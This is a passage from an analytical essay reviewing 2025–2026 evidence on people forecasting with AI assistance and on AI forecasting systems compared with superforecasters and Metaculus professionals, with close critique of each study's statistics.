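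The participants first practised with the correct answers, then saw predictions from an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and finally worked without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were usually close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only a yes-or-no classification. Only the group that saw the original probabilities became better calibrated. Its average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. Its members mostly learned to be less certain in general, and didn't become better than the other groups at telling the cells apart.

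The AI's error was useful because it was the opposite of the participants' own. They started out far too certain, and the cautious display made them less so. The noisy assistant erred towards overconfidence, so this finding doesn't explain its success. If anything, it suggests a possible harm, since *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites earlier evidence that people's confidence moves towards that of an AI they work with, making overconfident people worse calibrated. Schoenegger and colleagues scored a single number for each of their six main questions, with no range or stated confidence, so their results can't show whether the noisy assistant made its users too sure of themselves.

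## Later evidence on forecasting with AI and by AI alone

### People forecasting with AI

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment that recorded participants' forecasts before any of them consulted a chatbot, which Schoenegger and colleagues did not do. About 300 managers and executives predicted the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia one month ahead. According to Çelebi's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025), participants saw a chart of the recent price and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and everyone submitted a revised forecast.

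The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by \$5.11 on average, while the people who talked to peers lowered theirs by \$2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones, while the peer group's were more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals. The researchers interpreted this as overconfidence, but people may also have copied ChatGPT's number.

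The accuracy result depends on a single outcome. All 300 people forecast Nvidia's price on the same day, and if the stock had risen sharply that month, raising their forecasts by the same \$5 would have made the ChatGPT users more accurate. Recruiting more executives would give a better estimate of how far ChatGPT raises people's forecasts, but wouldn't show whether raising them is usually a mistake. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) give some reason to think it is. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, they found that LLMs extrapolate past trends too strongly when forecasting short-term returns, and that LLM forecasts are too optimistic.

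The executives also saw a price chart, so few could have been wrong by a factor of a thousand. If GPT-4-Turbo helped people in the 2023 experiment mainly by preventing wild guesses, ChatGPT had little chance to help the same way here.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot that compared forecasts by people alone, by AI alone, and by people with AI. Ming recruited 78 students and other adults in Berkeley, California, and put them in teams of three. Each team discussed ten questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on future events, but members entered their own forecasts. Fourteen teams each had access to one of four LLMs, and twelve had none. Ming later sorted the AI users into three working styles. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

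| Forecasters | Number | Mean score |
|---|---:|---:|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone | 4 models | 5.5 |
| "Automators", who adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| "Validators", who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| "Cyborgs", who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| All AI users (calculated from the three styles) | 42 | 13.6 |

On average, people using AI did only slightly better than people without it, and much worse than the models alone. Most AI users would have done better by submitting the model's forecast unchanged.

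Ming is mainly interested in the nine Cyborgs, who scored better than the best two models (4.6 each). But because Ming assigned the styles afterwards, we can't tell from the pilot whether reasoning back and forth makes people accurate or whether people who are already good at forecasting tend to work that way. The group is also very small, and its members were not independent cases because teammates shared the same questions and discussion. The difference between the Cyborgs and the average of the four models was not significant (p = .06).

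Some of the data also look odd. Ming excluded one person for a Brier score below zero, which suggests an error in the data or the calculation, because an average of squares can't be negative. The 95% confidence interval for people without AI runs only from 14.4 to 15.0, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 between individuals. Each person answered ten questions, and different teams got different questions, so luck alone should have produced a much wider spread. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a preregistered replication.

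Among people without AI, those who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability forecast clearly better (their scores correlated with forecasting error at around r = −0.45), but among AI users this link almost disappeared (r = −0.10). We would expect this if AI helped weaker forecasters most, which Schoenegger and colleagues predicted but did not find.

Ming gave another 30 people a weak model retrained to ask questions and withhold answers. Those Ming classed as would-be Automators scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI, so conversation without a forecast apparently did not help them. This is weak evidence that GPT-4-Turbo's numerical forecasts, and not just the conversation, helped people in 2023.

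In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) measured how far people move their forecasts towards advice. They had 69 people on a university course forecast quantities for an imaginary city, such as applications to a grant programme, and revise their forecasts after seeing advice. If someone's first forecast is 100, the advice is 200 and the final forecast is 155, the advice has a weight of 0.55. They estimated a weight of 0.65 for advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, and 0.55 for advice labelled as coming from either a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

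The confidence intervals overlap widely, and another way of calculating the weights gives 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, with the human expert highest. Liu and Sinchaisri had written all the numbers in advance, so no AI was involved. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a number with an AI label, and they seem to respond much as they do to an expert's. It also shows how easily people skip advice. When participants had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's number, they obtained it in only about half the rounds, and with a ten-character code in about a quarter. Schoenegger and colleagues required everyone to use the chatbot, so their results don't reflect this tendency to skip advice.

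### Shared errors and the accuracy of crowds

Giving AI advice a weight of about a half can make a crowd's average much less accurate. Suppose people's guesses average 100, which is the true value, and an AI tells all of them 140. If everyone gives the advice a weight of 0.55, the average moves to 122, and adding more people won't correct the error. Schoenegger and colleagues had worried about this, but their crowd results changed direction depending on whether they included the hash rate question.

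Spiro (2026) argues in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that different AIs make similar mistakes. If so, people would do little to avoid the problem by consulting different AIs. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people and concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

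The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it seems. Spiro defines the error as the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecast below 100% is therefore too low when the event happens, and every forecast above 0% is too high when it doesn't, so any two forecasters' errors almost always have the same sign. If half the events happened, two forecasters who chose their probabilities completely at random would have errors that correlate at 0.75. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

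Some evidence also suggests that different models can correct one another. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), forecasts improved when three different models reviewed each other's work, but not when three copies of the same model did. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that the experiment did not directly measure whether the different models' errors were more distinct than the copies' errors.

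Spiro then looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the site's combined human forecast just before November 2022 with the one just after 1 February 2023. The human forecasts moved towards the models' (r = 0.20), but both were also moving towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for this, a 10-percentage-point gap between the models' and human forecasts predicted a shift of only about 0.2 points towards the models (confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7).

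This is weak evidence that crowds are safe. Spiro calculates that the study had only 23% power, so it would miss an effect of the estimated size about three times in four. The later forecasts could also date from as early as two months after ChatGPT's launch, before the release of the models whose influence Spiro was trying to detect. Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to an AI, unlike people recruited through Prolific to forecast Bitcoin's hash rate. The Metaculus users' combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084 on the full set of questions, against 0.161 for the best of the three models.

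### AI forecasting alone

The gap between AI and good human forecasters has since narrowed a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet. Karger and Tetlock, two of Schoenegger's co-authors, helped create it. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) reported that superforecasters still outperformed every model.

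By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, did not differ significantly in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast (p = .41), and neither did systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between .14 and .16). Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information (which the 2023 assistants couldn't do), collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

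These p-values don't prove equality. The institute acknowledges that many of the confidence intervals overlap and describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even that. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters' scores come from a single round in July 2024, when they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and earlier research found that teams outperform individuals. The institute has to adjust for difficulty to compare the 2024 forecasts with AI forecasts on later questions, and it agrees that this comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared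 by early December.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters can see a recent market price or crowd forecast for each. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked this for 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, so simply submitting the market price would have beaten most of them. Only two entries came close to being demonstrably more accurate than the market: Cassi's system (p = .004) and the superforecasters' median (p = .017). Neither result survives a correction for 527 tests, though Dominus argues that no correction is needed because other people had already singled out those two entries. A system that only copied prices could at best match the market,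 so copying is unlikely to explain Cassi's score. The superforecasters had also seen the prices.

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same week. In its spring 2026 tournament, it used 99 questions to compare ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus had picked the bot team by its results on other questions, so luck on these 99 could not affect the selection.

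The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A score of zero is a tie. On yes-or-no questions, −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. The latest figure is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
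|---|---:|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals have been ahead of the bots every time, but in 2026 their lead was tiny and not statistically significant (p = .935 in the summer). In July, Good Judgment still cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", which the 2026 results no longer support. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer tournament.

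The people in these contests may have used AI themselves. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If Metaculus's professionals do the same, the bots forecast as well as people who have AI assistants.

### How long people will have something to add

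Schoenegger and colleagues had suggested that human help might matter only for a time, as in chess. Teams of a person and a chess program could once beat programs playing alone, but the programs later became so strong that the person had nothing useful to add.

Good Judgment expects human forecasters and AI to work together for longer, and argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". Its evidence from practice is thin. It says in *Not So Fast* that LLMs have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, but it calls this a small sample and gives no figures. Even if superforecasters are better than AI, the forecasts they make with AI will not necessarily be better than AI's own.

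Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, work out when combining people and AI should beat either alone. In their procedure, a person and an AI answer a two-choice question independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose each person is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The procedure is then right about 86% of the time, better than the AI alone and better than a majority vote of three people (84%). But if the AI is right 95% of the time, the procedure is right only about 92% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

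On this account, the chess analogy and Good Judgment's position could both be right, at different times. Professionals and AI should have the most to gain from each other when they are about equally accurate, provided that their errors differ enough. For most other people, that stage may already be over. The participants in Ming's pilot were far less accurate than the models, and on average their involvement lost much of the models' accuracy.

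That changes what the 2024 result means in practice. In 2023, GPT-4 forecast worse than a human crowd, so it made sense to ask how much an assistant could improve a person's forecast. In late 2026, someone who can use a leading AI forecaster also has to decide whether to change its forecast at all. The experiment doesn't help with that decision because it gave no comparable score for the assistants alone.

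The answer may also depend on the kind of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI already matches or beats top people on traditional forecasting questions, and that general chatbots are about six months behind specialised systems. But he considers it unknown how well this performance carries over to conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, but the six questions from 2023 included none, and neither did most of the later tests.
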